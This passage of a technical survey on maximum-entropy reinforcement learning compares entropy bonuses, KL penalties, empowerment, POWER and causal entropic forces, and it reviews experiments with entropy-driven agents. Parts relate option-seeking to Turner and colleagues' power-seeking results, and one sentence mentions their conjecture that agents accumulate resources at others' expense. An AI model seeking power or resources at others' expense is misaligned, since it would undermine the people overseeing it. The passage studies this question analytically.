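With continuous actions, the entropy bonus can also be negative. A uniform choice from an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which is below 0 when w is less than 1. An agent whose actions range from −0.25 to 0.25 therefore loses at least 0.69α per step, and Yu and colleagues note that such an agent tends to end episodes too early. Expressing the same movement in centimetres instead of metres would add ln 100 to its entropy, so whether the bonus favours survival depends on the units.

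### More random actions but less control

The entropy bonus can also draw an agent away from the only state where its choice matters. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example where actions are numbers between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a "good" state, and any other leads to a "bad" one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 lead to a final reward of 1, and all others lead to −20. In the bad state, every action leads to a reward of −1.

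An optimal agent goes to the good state and picks a safe action. A maximum-entropy agent has to keep its actions within a tenth of the range in the good state, which gives an entropy of ln 0.2. In the bad state its actions make no difference, so it can use the whole range, which gives an entropy of ln 2. At α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the soft values of the good and bad states are about −0.62 and −0.30, so the agent goes to the bad state about 58% of the time. Soft actor-critic had to use a bell-shaped distribution of actions, and it centred that distribution on the half of the range that leads to the bad state. PPO, a standard algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used without the entropy objective, learned to go to the good state.

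The good state leads to either of two outcomes and the bad state to only one. If the outcomes had independent uniform rewards, the good state would have a POWER of 2/3 and the bad state 1/2. Here the entropy bonus favours the state with less POWER.

In this example, a more patient agent gives the entropy bonus less weight relative to the final reward, because the entropy arrives one step earlier. The agent favours the bad state when α is above about 0.87γ, so at α = 0.6 it favours the bad state at γ = 0.5 and the good one at γ = 0.99. The effect of patience on a maximum-entropy agent thus depends on whether the extra entropy or the reward comes later.

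Zhang and colleagues generalise the example to a theorem. For any state in a Markov decision process with continuous actions, and any distribution over the actions there, one can add states that make this distribution the maximum-entropy policy without changing the ordinary optimal policy. They add a new state after each possible next step, where some actions lead onwards and others lead to a dead end. Adjusting the range of actions that lead to the dead end, and the reward there, gives the new state whatever soft value is needed. No general rule can therefore predict a maximum-entropy agent's choices from the ordinary optimal policy.

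### Infinitely patient agents

As γ approaches 1, the soft value of a room with endless choices grows without limit. Multiplying it by 1 − γ gives a finite limit equal to the average reward per step plus α times the entropy rate (the average entropy per step). *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) trains agents on a version of this objective with a KL penalty. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) argues that average reward is a better objective for exploration than discounted reward.

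With no rewards, the agent maximises its entropy rate. In *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, Burda, Duda and colleagues (2008) worked out the highest possible rate for a particle that moves at random between connected points. If the number of paths of length t grows like λᵗ, the highest rate is ln λ. They call the process that achieves it the maximal entropy random walk. If every point has k exits, there are kᵗ paths of length t from each starting point (*The various facets of random walk entropy*, 2010), so the rate is ln k.

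The soft Bellman equation leads to the same process. In a deterministic world with no rewards, it is

exp(V(s)/α) = sum of exp(γV(s′)/α) over the available actions.

When γ is close to 1, V(s)/α is approximately ln λ/(1 − γ) + ln ψ(s), where the first part is the same everywhere and ψ(s) measures how favourable state s is. Substituting this into the equation and letting γ approach 1 gives

λψ(s) = sum of ψ(s′) over the available actions.

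The number λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of available moves, and the numbers ψ form the corresponding eigenvector. The agent moves from s to s′ with probability ψ(s′)/(λψ(s)), the same rule that Burda and colleagues give.

For example, suppose the agent can stay in state X or step to state Y, from which it must return to X. The number of paths grows by a factor of about 1.618, the golden ratio, with each step. An infinitely patient agent stays in X with probability 1/1.618, or 62%, because Y offers no choice. A less patient agent stays 50% of the time at γ = 0, 57% at γ = 0.5 and 61% at γ = 0.9. As γ rises from 0 to 1, an agent with no rewards changes from an ordinary random walker, which chooses every exit with equal probability, into the maximal entropy walker.

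This change can matter a great deal in larger spaces. Burda and colleagues removed a small fraction of the links from a 40 × 40 grid. In the long run, an ordinary random walker visits a point missing one link three quarters as often as a point with all its links. When they removed enough links, the maximal entropy walker spent nearly all its time in one roughly circular region where no links were missing. They argue that in a large enough grid, any fraction of missing links has this effect.

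The walker can always leave that region and come back. Such reversible moves make every location equally powerful for an optimal agent with γ = 1, as in the maze that Harris and simonsdsuo studied. An infinitely patient agent that seeks only entropy still strongly prefers the most open area, because every step it spends elsewhere lowers its entropy rate.

Adding rewards multiplies the table's entry for each available move by exp(reward/α). The largest eigenvalue becomes exp(θ/α), where θ is the best achievable rate of reward plus α times entropy. *EVAL* (2025) gives the solution for a KL penalty, where each entry is also multiplied by the move's reference probability and the table is called a tilted matrix. With a KL penalty and no rewards, the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the best rate is 0, so even an infinitely patient agent is indifferent to how many options it has.

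*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* assumes that the best achievable rate is the same from every starting point, which excludes choices that the agent can't undo. *Generalized optimal paths and weight distributions revealed through the large deviations* (2020) extends the maximal entropy walk to networks with one-way links. If such links lead to separate regions, each region has its own rate, and an infinitely patient agent goes to the region with the highest rate it can reach.

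### Path growth and the number of final states

An optimal agent with γ = 1 chooses between regions based on the cycles they contain, and by Turner and colleagues' theorem it tends to choose the region with the larger set of cycles. A maximum-entropy agent instead chooses based on how fast the number of paths in each region grows, so the two kinds of agent can prefer opposite regions.

Suppose one action leads to a single choice among 1,000 final states. Another action leads to a pair of states where the agent can stay or switch at every step forever. If all 1,002 states have independent rewards from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best place to stay. A fully patient optimal agent therefore takes the first action for 99.8% of reward functions. If the rewards are uniformly distributed, the state before the 1,000 final states has a POWER of 0.999, while each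 state in the pair has a POWER of 0.667.

For a maximum-entropy agent with no rewards, the single choice is worth α ln 1,000, or 6.9α, at every discount factor. The pair is worth α ln 2/(1 − γ), which is 1.4α at γ = 0.5 and 69α at γ = 0.99. The agent takes the action leading to the single choice 94% of the time at γ = 0.5, begins to prefer the pair at about γ = 0.90, and almost never takes the first action at γ = 0.99. Discounting therefore reverses this agent's preference, whereas with a reward at every step it changed only the preference's strength. The reversal happens because the single choice provides all its entropy at once, while the pair provides it over time.

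When the states have rewards, the temperature determines which kind of counting matters to a very patient agent. Suppose each state gives a fixed reward per step, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of the 1,000 final states gives about 0.999 per step. A pair with rewards a and b gives α ln[exp(a/α) + exp(b/α)] per step, including the entropy bonus. An infinitely patient agent chooses the pair for 0.2% of reward draws as α approaches 0, about 2% at α = 0.1 and 34% at α = 0.5. Above α = 1/ln 2 (about 1.44), it always chooses the pair, because the bonus alone is worth more than the highest possible reward.

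Patience can also keep an agent away from places with high entropy if they threaten its survival. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent in four connected rooms that used one unit of energy per step and had to find food to stay alive. One room was noisy, so every action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring position. They varied γ and the weight of the bonus for unpredictable next states, but kept the temperature on the agent's own actions fixed. A higher weight made the agent spend more time in the noisy room. A higher γ reduced this time because the agent couldn't reliably reach food there, and it would gain no more entropy once it ran out of energy.

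### Temperatures close to zero

If γ is fixed and one plan is strictly best, all of these rules approach the optimal choice as α falls to 0. For KL-regularised agents in a finite environment, Müller and Cayci (2024) prove in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that the loss in reward shrinks roughly like exp(−Δ/α), where Δ depends on the problem. Halving an already low temperature therefore roughly squares a small loss, for example from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million. Earlier general results guaranteed only that the loss shrinks at least in proportion to α.

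Ties are an exception, because low temperatures don't remove the preference for options that breaks them. With no reward on either side, the odds at γ = 0.9 are 512 to 1 at every temperature above 0.

A KL penalty breaks ties differently from an entropy bonus. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, the KL-regularised policy approaches the optimal policy that diverges least from the reference policy as the temperature falls to zero. Suppose A and B in the fork are equally good, C is much worse, γ is close to 1, and the reference policy is uniform. If the agent stops, it incurs no further divergence. If it continues, it must avoid C, and doing so incurs a penalty of α ln 2. At very low temperatures it therefore continues a third of the time, while an agent with an entropy bonus continues half the time.

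Jhaveri and colleagues also describe a way to remove this bias by having the agent calculate its action values at one temperature and choose at another. If the first temperature falls to 0 faster than the second, later entropy and penalties stop affecting the choice. With a uniform reference policy, the agent ends up choosing each optimal action equally often, so in this example it continues half the time.

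### The four rules compared

A final version of the fork allows a direct comparison. A, B and C give rewards of 10, 5 and 0 per step, in any order. "Stop" leads to A, and "continue" leads to a room where the agent chooses between B and C. Rewards start as soon as the agent reaches A or makes this choice, so they begin at the same time on both sides. The choice between B and C is either permanent or made again at every step.

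Let a, b and c be the rewards at A, B and C. With an entropy bonus, the odds of continuing are

- lasting choice: {[exp(b/ω) + exp(c/ω)]/exp(a/ω)}^γ, where ω = α(1 − γ)
- choice at every step: {[exp(b/α) + exp(c/α)]/exp(a/α)}^(γ/(1 − γ)).

For a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, one halves the sum inside the square brackets.

An optimal agent continues in four of the six assignments at every γ above 0, so its mean probability of continuing is 66.7%. Each table cell gives the orbit count and this mean probability for the agent in question. "Stays" means the mean is within half a percentage point of the optimal agent's, "fades" means it is below that range, and "strengthens" means it is above it.

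| Rule | α = 1, γ = 0.5 | α = 1, γ = 0.99 | α = 100, γ = 0.5 | α = 100, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome softmax, lasting choice | 4/6*, 66.7%, stays | 4/6*, 66.7%, stays | 6/6*, 66.7%, stays | 4/6*, 66.7%, stays |
| Action softmax, either kind of choice | 4/6, 66.7%, stays | 4/6, 66.7%, stays | 4/6, 50.8%, fades | 4/6, 66.7%, stays |
| Entropy bonus, lasting choice | 4/6, 66.7%, stays | 4/6, 66.7%, stays | 6/6, 58.6%, fades | 4/6, 66.7%, stays |
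| Entropy bonus, choice at every step | 4/6, 66.7%, stays | 4/6, 66.7%, stays | 6/6, 66.7%, stays | 6/6, 100%, strengthens |
| KL penalty, lasting choice | 4/6†, 66.5%, stays | 4/6†, 66.7%, stays | 4/6, 50.0%, fades | 4/6, 66.3%, stays |
| KL penalty, choice at every step | 4/6†, 66.3%, stays | 4/6†, 66.7%, stays | 4/6, 50.0%, fades | 4/6, 51.0%, fades |

\* Turner and Tadepalli's two-to-one guarantee applies. The exact counts and means are direct calculations.

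† Jhaveri et al. and Müller & Cayci prove that the policy approaches the optimal one as α falls to 0. The figures at α = 1 are direct calculations.

Unmarked cells contain only direct calculations. The table has no row for an outcome softmax with a choice at every step, because the agent would have infinitely many plans to draw from.

The preference for options strengthens only when the agent has an entropy bonus, a high temperature, a high discount factor and choices that never run out. With a choice at every step and α above 10.4, the agent favours continuing in all six assignments at every γ above 0, and raising γ strengthens this preference. With a lasting choice, the agent favours continuing in all six only when α(1 − γ) is above 10.4. Raising γ then makes rewards matter more relative to the single bonus, so at α = 100 the orbit count falls from 6/6 to 4/6 as γ rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

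With an entropy bonus and a choice at every step, the mean probability of continuing is 66.7% at α = 100 and γ = 0.5, but this value is partly a coincidence. At very high temperatures, the odds of continuing are close to 2^(γ/(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.5, that gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of two-thirds. The mean probability is about 52% at γ = 0.1 and over 99% at γ = 0.9.

Patience also affects a KL-regularised agent differently in the two versions. With a lasting choice, the agent incurs the penalty for favouring the better of B and C only once, so a high γ brings its behaviour close to optimal. With a choice at every step, it incurs the penalty each time. At α = 100, when A gives 5 and B and C give 10 and 0, continuing is worth only about 0.12 per step more than stopping. The mean probability of continuing therefore rises slowly with patience, from 51% at γ = 0.99 to 59% at γ = 0.999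 and 67% at γ = 0.9999.

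## Is the entropy bonus the same thing as empowerment?

Empowerment is a measure of an agent's options that, like an entropy bonus, needs no reward function. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with the board game Othello, where having more moves available generally helps. An entropy bonus is similar to counting moves. Klyubin and colleagues object to counting moves because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. They instead measure how much of the agent's choice can be recovered from what it later senses.

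### Empowerment as a channel capacity

The mutual information between an action A and the resulting state S′ is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A|S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A).

Here H(A|S′) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once the resulting state is known. The capacity of a communication channel is the largest mutual information between its input and output that any choice of inputs can produce. Empowerment treats the agent's next n actions as the input and the state after n steps as the output:

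Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ), starting from state s.

The maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. If the agent can't observe the whole state, its sensor reading replaces Sₙ.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, work out the deterministic case, where each action sequence leads to exactly one state. H(Sₙ|A₁, …, Aₙ) is then 0, leaving only H(Sₙ) to maximise. H(Sₙ) is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after n steps.

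In the fork, the agent can be in A, B or C after two steps, so the start has a two-step empowerment of ln 3. An undiscounted maximum-entropy agent with no rewards gives the start a soft value of α ln 3. The two measures agree here because each path leads to a different state.

### Three cases where the measures differ

An entropy bonus rewards H(A), while empowerment subtracts H(A|S′), the part of the choice that leaves no trace in the result. This makes a difference in three cases:

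| Case | Highest action entropy, undiscounted | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Original fork, two steps | ln 3 = 1.10 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Fork with nine stop buttons, two steps | ln 11 = 2.40 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Room with nine actions and random effects, one step | ln 9 = 2.20 | 0 |
| Two routes that lead to the same state, two steps | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0 |

Klyubin and colleagues group actions that have the same effect into one "logical" action, so extra stop buttons don't increase empowerment. This solves the problem of duplicate actions, but the modeller still has to decide which results count as different. In their example, an agent can turn a page with its left or right hand. The result is the same if the agent senses only which page is open, but different if it also feels its hands move.

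In the room with random effects, an observer can't infer anything about the action from the resulting state, so empowerment is zero. The agent can still collect the full entropy bonus by choosing evenly among nine actions. A smaller amount of noise reduces empowerment, but not to zero. If each of two buttons has the other's effect 10% of the time, one-step empowerment is 0.37 instead of ln 2 (about 0.69), while the highest action entropy is still ln 2.

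Empowerment can be much lower than action entropy in open spaces, where many action sequences lead to the same state. Salge and colleagues describe a maze where the agent can stay put or try to move in four directions, and moving into a wall has no effect. There are 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. In the middle of a large open area, these lead to only 61 different cells, so five-step empowerment is 4.11, while action entropy can reach 8.05. In a corner, they lead to 21 cells, and empowerment falls to 3.04. The highest action entropy is still 8.05 because the agent has five actions everywhere. Empowerment therefore gives the agent a reason to leave the corner, but an entropy bonus does not.

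### Having options and using them

An entropy bonus also differs from empowerment in that it adds up along the path. Empowerment depends only on the state after exactly n steps and has no discount factor. Suppose a corridor of ten forced steps leads to a choice among 1,000 final states. At the corridor's entrance, five-step empowerment is 0 and eleven-step empowerment is ln 1,000, or 6.9. For an agent with no rewards and γ = 0.9, the entrance has a soft value of 2.4α.

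Empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent does. Salge and colleagues point out that the action distribution that achieves the maximum is generally not the one an empowerment-driven agent follows. Such an agent usually moves to whichever nearby state has the highest empowerment. In the fork, A has an empowerment of 0 and the halfway state has ln 2, so this agent always continues. An undiscounted maximum-entropy agent with no rewards continues only two thirds of the time.

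The difference is larger if the agent can also wait at the halfway state. An agent that maximises one-step empowerment waits forever, because choosing B or C would leave it with no options. A maximum-entropy agent eventually chooses B or C, because it gets the entropy bonus for using its options, not just for having them. With γ = 0.9 and no rewards, it waits about 80% of the time at each step, so it commits after about five choices on average.

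Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found the same difference in simulations of a gridworld and a pole on a cart. Their empowerment maximisers settled into highly predictable behaviour, and the only randomness came from errors in estimating empowerment. They were predictable largely because they always moved to the state with the highest empowerment. If the agent in the original fork instead followed the distribution that achieves the two-step maximum, it would reach A, B and C equally often, as the undiscounted maximum-entropy agent does.

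Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also note that empowerment over several steps is not the sum of the empowerment at each step, so it can't simply replace the entropy term in a Bellman equation. They suggest an approximation that rewards action entropy and penalises unpredictable next states. The penalty can cancel the bonus in the room with random effects, but not the bonus from duplicate stop buttons, whose effects are perfectly predictable.

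Most calculations of empowerment also assume that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms. In one room, "left" leads to B and "right" to C, and in the other they are reversed. If the agent must choose before the toss, its choice has no effect on the odds of reaching B or C, so its empowerment is 0. An agent that sees which room it is in before choosing can decide where it ends up, so its empowerment is ln 2. Salge and colleagues expect such feedback to make little difference in most situations. A maximum-entropy policy always includes it, because the agent chooses each action after seeing the current state.

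### Objections to empowerment as a measure of control

Turner and colleagues compare empowerment with POWER, their average of optimal values over many reward functions. They object that empowerment's horizon n is arbitrary and unrelated to the agent's discount factor, and that empowerment may not converge as n grows.

For example, suppose the agent can step from a central room to either of two side rooms, from which it must return. Starting from the centre, it can be in either of two places after an odd number of steps but only one after an even number, so its empowerment alternates between ln 2 and 0 as the number of steps grows. By contrast, if rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the centre's POWER approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

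Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment ignores whether an agent can control successive states independently. Suppose the agent passes through one of two intermediate states and then enters one of two final states. In one environment, the intermediate state determines the final state, and in the other the agent can choose both freely. Empowerment is ln 2 in both environments for every n. But if one intermediate state and one final state each give a reward, only the agent with both choices can be sure of collecting both.

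Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment might be repaired by measuring the capacity between the agent's actions and the whole sequence of states that follows. Klyubin and colleagues had already mentioned a version that uses the full sequence of sensor readings. In a deterministic environment, this capacity is the logarithm of the number of possible state sequences, which is ln 2 in the first environment and ln 4 in the second. This change brings empowerment much closer to an undiscounted entropy bonus, which counts action sequences. The two agree if every action in a state leads to a different next state.

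The repaired measure can still grow without limit if the agent can choose at every step forever. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest considering only stationary policies, which treat a state the same way on every visit. If an agent can stay or switch between two states at each step, there are 2ⁿ sequences of n moves. Deterministic stationary policies produce only three: stay, switch once and stay there, or alternate forever. The capacity is then ln 3, however long the sequence. Turner and colleagues still prefer POWER for Markov decision processes because its definition uses optimal value.

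### Combining empowerment with reward

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, add up one-step empowerment along the agent's path. At each step, the agent receives its reward plus a weight times

ln q(a|s, s′) − ln π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and q(a|s, s′) is the probability that the action was a, given the state s before it and the state s′ after it. The bonus is largest for actions that are hard to predict beforehand but easy to identify afterwards. On average, it equals the mutual information between the action and the next state.

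With a weight of 1 on reward and α on empowerment, the Bellman equation is

V(s) = α ln Σ exp{[r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)]/α + E ln q(a|s, s′)}.

This is the soft Bellman equation with one extra term. If the action can always be inferred from the next state, q is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the extra term disappears. If the next state carries no information about the action, q equals π and the agent receives no bonus for acting randomly.

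In the fork with nine stop buttons and no rewards, an observer who sees the agent arrive at A can only guess which button it pressed. If the agent presses all nine equally often, q is 1/9 for each. The nine terms in the sum then add up to 1, the same as for a single button. The agent therefore continues with probability 2^γ/(1 + 2^γ), as in the original fork.

In a deterministic, undiscounted environment with finite paths and no rewards, V(s)/α is the logarithm of the number of distinct state sequences from s, so two routes to the same final state count separately if they pass through different states. V(s)/α equals the repaired version of empowerment when each policy can choose freely at every state on its path.

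Leibfried and colleagues give reward and empowerment separate weights. Only their ratio affects behaviour, and the empowerment weight divided by the reward weight acts as the temperature. Setting the empowerment weight to 0 gives an ordinary optimal agent. If the reward weight is 0 instead, the agent seeks only cumulative empowerment, which reduces to ordinary one-step empowerment as γ approaches 0. Fixing q at the same uniform distribution in every state gives the usual entropy bonus, up to a constant.

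Leibfried and colleagues prove that for γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the equation has exactly one solution. Finding it is harder than solving the soft Bellman equation because q and the policy depend on each other. Their algorithm alternates between updating q and updating the policy before each update of the values.

Leibfried and colleagues also tested neural-network versions on simulated robots. One version used the combined objective directly, while the other learned empowerment separately and added it to the rewards of soft actor-critic. Both initially learned faster than the standard algorithms on three pendulum tasks, and each also helped on some harder tasks. Neither was consistently better than soft actor-critic by the end of training. They suggest this is because the states with the highest rewards may have low empowerment. An agent may have to give up options to finish a task.

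### Causal entropic forces

In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a related idea in physics. They calculated the entropy of all the paths a system could take over a fixed period. A "causal entropic force" then pushes the system in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest. The force is proportional to a constant they call a temperature. Raising this temperature strengthens the push towards states with many possible futures, but doesn't by itself make the system's movements more random.

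*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes the causal entropic principle as treating every available future path as equally probable. An undiscounted maximum-entropy agent with no rewards also makes every path equally probable if the environment is deterministic and paths are finite. However, a causal entropic force counts paths that result from noise as well as those the agent could choose. A room where everything happens at random can therefore have high path entropy and no empowerment.

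Salge and colleagues describe the principle as a simpler "proto-empowerment" that does not refer to an agent's own autonomy. Kiefer (2025) discusses a closer link in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*. If the agent acts only at the first step and the system then runs on its own, a generalised form of empowerment corresponds to a controlled version of the causal entropic force.

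Wissner-Gross and Freer reported that their force could balance a pole, keep a particle near the centre of a box and produce apparent tool use. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that their definition can't explain the simpler results. Suppose the system moves at each step by a predictable amount plus Gaussian noise. The entropy of each step then depends only on how spread out the noise is. If the noise is the same everywhere, the total entropy of the path is the same from every starting point, so the force is zero.

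Kappen considers several ways to avoid this result. Path entropy has no finite value as the time steps shrink to zero, and replacing it with relative entropy requires a reference process that Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify. Walls that absorb the particle could create a force, but the walls in their model were elastic. Leaving some variables unobserved might explain the tool use, but not the behaviour of the pole or the particle in a box. Kappen's argument shows that the stated formula needs further assumptions to produce the reported behaviour, not that keeping futures open is useless.

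Kiefer raises a more general problem for theories that derive survival from entropy. Simulations usually represent death as an absorbing state with no further entropy. But physically, a dying organism breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, which increases entropy, so an agent that sought entropy without limits should find death attractive. Kiefer concludes that such theories already assume a boundary between the agent and its environment, and therefore that the agent must stay in control. Empowerment makes this requirement explicit by counting only differences the agent can produce.

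### Variety in future states

In *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures*, Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2026) reward an agent for the variety of states and actions it will encounter. At each step, they calculate how often the agent will visit each one in future, giving more weight to earlier visits. The bonus is λ times the entropy of this distribution relative to a target distribution, which is usually uniform. The designer can instead count only certain features, such as the agent's position.

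The discount factor appears in both the distribution of future visits and the sum of the bonuses. The weight λ acts as a temperature because it trades variety against reward, but a high λ doesn't necessarily make the agent's actions random. Suppose the agent always walks around the same circle of four rooms. Its action entropy is 0, but the entropy of its future positions is 1.14 at γ = 0.5 and 1.38 at γ = 0.9, close to the maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39.

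Earlier methods rewarded the entropy of the agent's visits pooled across episodes. An agent could earn a high bonus by picking one of four rooms at random at the start of each episode and staying there. Under Bolland and colleagues' objective, that agent would earn little after entering the room, because its later visits would all be to the same room. They prove that their objective is a lower bound on the earlier objective when an error term is small. The error disappears as γ approaches 1 if the agent's visits settle into a stable long-run pattern.

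Bolland and colleagues compared both objectives with ordinary action entropy in grid mazes, counting only the agent's position. In the mazes that were harder to explore, both objectives based on visits produced much more varied positions than action entropy. Agents trained with the new objective learned fastest and usually showed the most variety within an episode. When the agents also had a goal to reach, most methods performed similarly. Learning became unstable when γ was close to 1, and the agents still needed an action-entropy bonus to keep training stable.

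### What each measure counts as an option

The definition of an option matters a lot in the earlier choice between 1,000 final states and a pair of states where the agent can stay or switch forever. The table shows which action each measure favours for a very patient agent with no known rewards. For the causal entropic force, the table uses a discrete-time version with equally probable paths.

| Measure | What counts as an option | Temperature | Horizon | Favours |
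|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Each available action, at every step | α | γ | The pair |
| Empowerment | Each distinguishable state the agent can bring about after n steps | None | n | The final states, at every n |
| POWER | Each route that could be best for some reward function | None | γ | The final states |
| Leibfried and colleagues | Each distinguishable next state the agent can bring about, at every step | Empowerment weight divided by reward weight | γ | The pair |
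| Causal entropic force | Each possible path, whether or not the agent chooses it | Strength of the force | Fixed period | The pair, if the period is at least 10 steps |
| Bolland and colleagues | Each state, action or feature the agent will encounter | λ | γ, used twice | The pair |

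## What have experiments with entropy-driven agents shown?

If an agent gets no reward except entropy, any survival or food-gathering must come from the entropy bonus and the rules of its world. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built such agents to test their theory of behaviour, the maximum occupancy principle. The agents receive α for each unit of entropy in their own actions and, in some experiments, β for each unit of entropy in the next state. An agent that dies receives nothing more.

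In the four main experiments, α was 1 and β was 0. The comparison agents instead received a reward of 1 for every step they stayed alive. To make them less predictable, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had them act at random a fraction ε of the time, and usually chose ε so that both kinds of agent lived about equally long.

| World | What kills the agent | γ | Random actions by the rewarded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
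| Four rooms, 104 positions | Running out of energy | 0.99 | 45% |
| Cat and mouse, 33 positions for the mouse | Running out of energy or being caught | 0.98 | 6% in the standard version |
| Pole on a moving cart | Reaching the end of the track or tilting the pole beyond 36° | 0.98 | None, then enough to match lifetimes |
| Four-legged robot | Lowering or raising its body too far | 0.999 | Enough to match lifetimes |

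Matching lifetimes makes it easier to compare how varied the agents' behaviour is. It also means the experiments can't show whether entropy-driven agents survive better than agents rewarded for survival. The experiments don't test temperature either, because α cancels out when there is no reward and β is 0.

### Four rooms with food

Each room was a 5 × 5 grid with food in the corner furthest from the doorways. The agent could step to any neighbouring position, including diagonally, or stay put, but it could not try to walk into a wall. Every step used one unit of energy from a store of up to 100. In the main comparison, food restored 10 units at a time and a run lasted up to 50,000 steps.

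The entropy-driven agent roamed through all four rooms. Unless food provided very little energy, it visited every position at least once in a run. The rewarded agent spent most of its time near one food source, even though almost half its actions were random. An agent that always acted at random starved before covering much of the space.

Eating counts as both survival and resource-gathering here. It reduces the agent's entropy at first but lets it collect more later. Only four of the nine actions are available in a corner, so the bonus there is at most ln 4 per step instead of ln 9. When the agent's energy was low, it headed for the food with little or no randomness.

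This reliability depends on the high discount factor. If one action were fatal and another left nine actions available at every step forever, the odds of choosing to live would be 9 to 1 at γ = 0.5 and about 10⁹⁴ to 1 at γ = 0.99. Walls and hunger make the odds in the four rooms less extreme, but an agent with a much lower discount factor would still starve more often.

The agent did not gather as much food as it could. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that agents with a large energy store ignored food most of the time, while those with a small store ate often. When they added a reward for eating and varied the temperature α, the agent ate as often as an ordinary reward maximiser at low temperatures and much less at high ones. The experiment provides little evidence about Turner and colleagues' conjecture that agents accumulate resources at others' expense, because the store had a limit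 and no other agent needed the food.

Roaming is a less clear case of keeping options open. A well-fed agent can walk from one room to another and back, so visiting a room doesn't preserve an option the agent would otherwise lose. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues measured where the agents went, how long they lived and how often they ate, but they didn't measure POWER.

The results also depend on how the modeller counts actions. The agent behaved differently when it had nine actions at every position, even next to walls. An agent with a KL penalty and a uniform reference policy died very quickly in the same rooms, because without rewards it acted at random.

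### A mouse, a pole and a robot

In the second world, the agent was a mouse and a simple program moved a cat, usually towards the mouse. The mouse had a home that the cat could not enter, but the only food was outside it. An obstacle stood in the middle of the arena with a gap at each end. The mouse often lured the cat round the obstacle, then reached the food while the cat was out of the way.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues counted these circuits. The entropy-driven mouse ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while up to 90% of the rewarded mouse's circuits were clockwise. Both mice had learned to lure the cat away, so the difference is evidence that the entropy-driven mouse's survival behaviour was more varied, but not that it survived better. The entropy-driven mouse fled from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught to reach the food when it was close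 to starving.

In the third world, the agent pushed a cart carrying a pole left or right, weakly or strongly, or did nothing. The rewarded agent kept the pole nearly upright, as far as possible from the angles that would kill the agent. The entropy-driven agent let the pole swing widely and used much more of the track. When the rewarded agent acted at random often enough for its lifetime to match the entropy-driven agent's, its pole still moved less.

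An agent that maximised empowerment also kept the pole close to upright, where empowerment is highest. In this task, that position is best for both safety and control, but the entropy-driven agent often left it. It avoided death but gave up some of its safety margin to vary its behaviour.

The robot was a much larger test. Its movements and joint positions are continuous, so Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues could not calculate the best policy directly. They trained five copies with soft actor-critic for three million steps each, with every reward set to zero. The robots learned to stay up and walk around, and sometimes jumped or spun. The rewarded robots lived about as long but travelled much less, and their most common speed was close to zero.

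In a second version, the robot began with 200 units of energy, used one per step, and could eat at only one place, some distance away. The entropy-driven robots went directly to the food, usually reaching it sooner than the rewarded robots, and then wandered off in varied directions. One of the five rewarded robots often failed to find the food. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues left that robot out of the comparison, which made the rewarded group look better than it was.

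Tools are another kind of resource. *Emergent Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle* describes entropy-driven agents that moved towards objects they could play with or use to reach larger areas. Using a tool to reach new places is a clearer example of gaining options than exploring rooms that are already open.

### Unpredictable surroundings

The remaining experiments used a positive β. In one, the noisy room, a higher β attracted the agent to the room and a higher γ kept it away. Without rewards, behaviour depends only on the ratio β/α, so doubling β has the same effect as halving α. The noisy room is therefore a rare test that varies both the horizon and, indirectly, the temperature.

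The pole and robot experiments also had noisy versions. On one half of the cart's track, pushes sometimes had no effect. An agent with β = 0 avoided that half more as failures became more common. An agent with β = 1 preferred it, which shortened its life considerably at some failure rates. The robot with β = 0 avoided a noisy half of its arena when the noise was strong enough to make it fall. Raising β made the robot return to that half, with little effect on how long it lived.

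In another experiment, the agent shared a 5 × 5 field with a pet that moved at random. A fence down the middle could confine the pet but not the agent, and a lever in one corner opened and closed the fence. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues raised β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 70 simulations at each value. At β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, because the lever was one more action available in that corner and the agent used it without regard to the pet. At β = 1, the agent kept the fence open almost all the time, although this meant using the lever less.

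Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, but the agent received its bonus because the pet's position was unpredictable, not because the pet could move freely. The agent would have received the same bonus for a ball rolling at random, and a smaller one for a pet that always walked straight to its bed. A negative β, which they suggest for approximating empowerment, would give the agent a reason to keep the pet shut in.

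### How long the agents live

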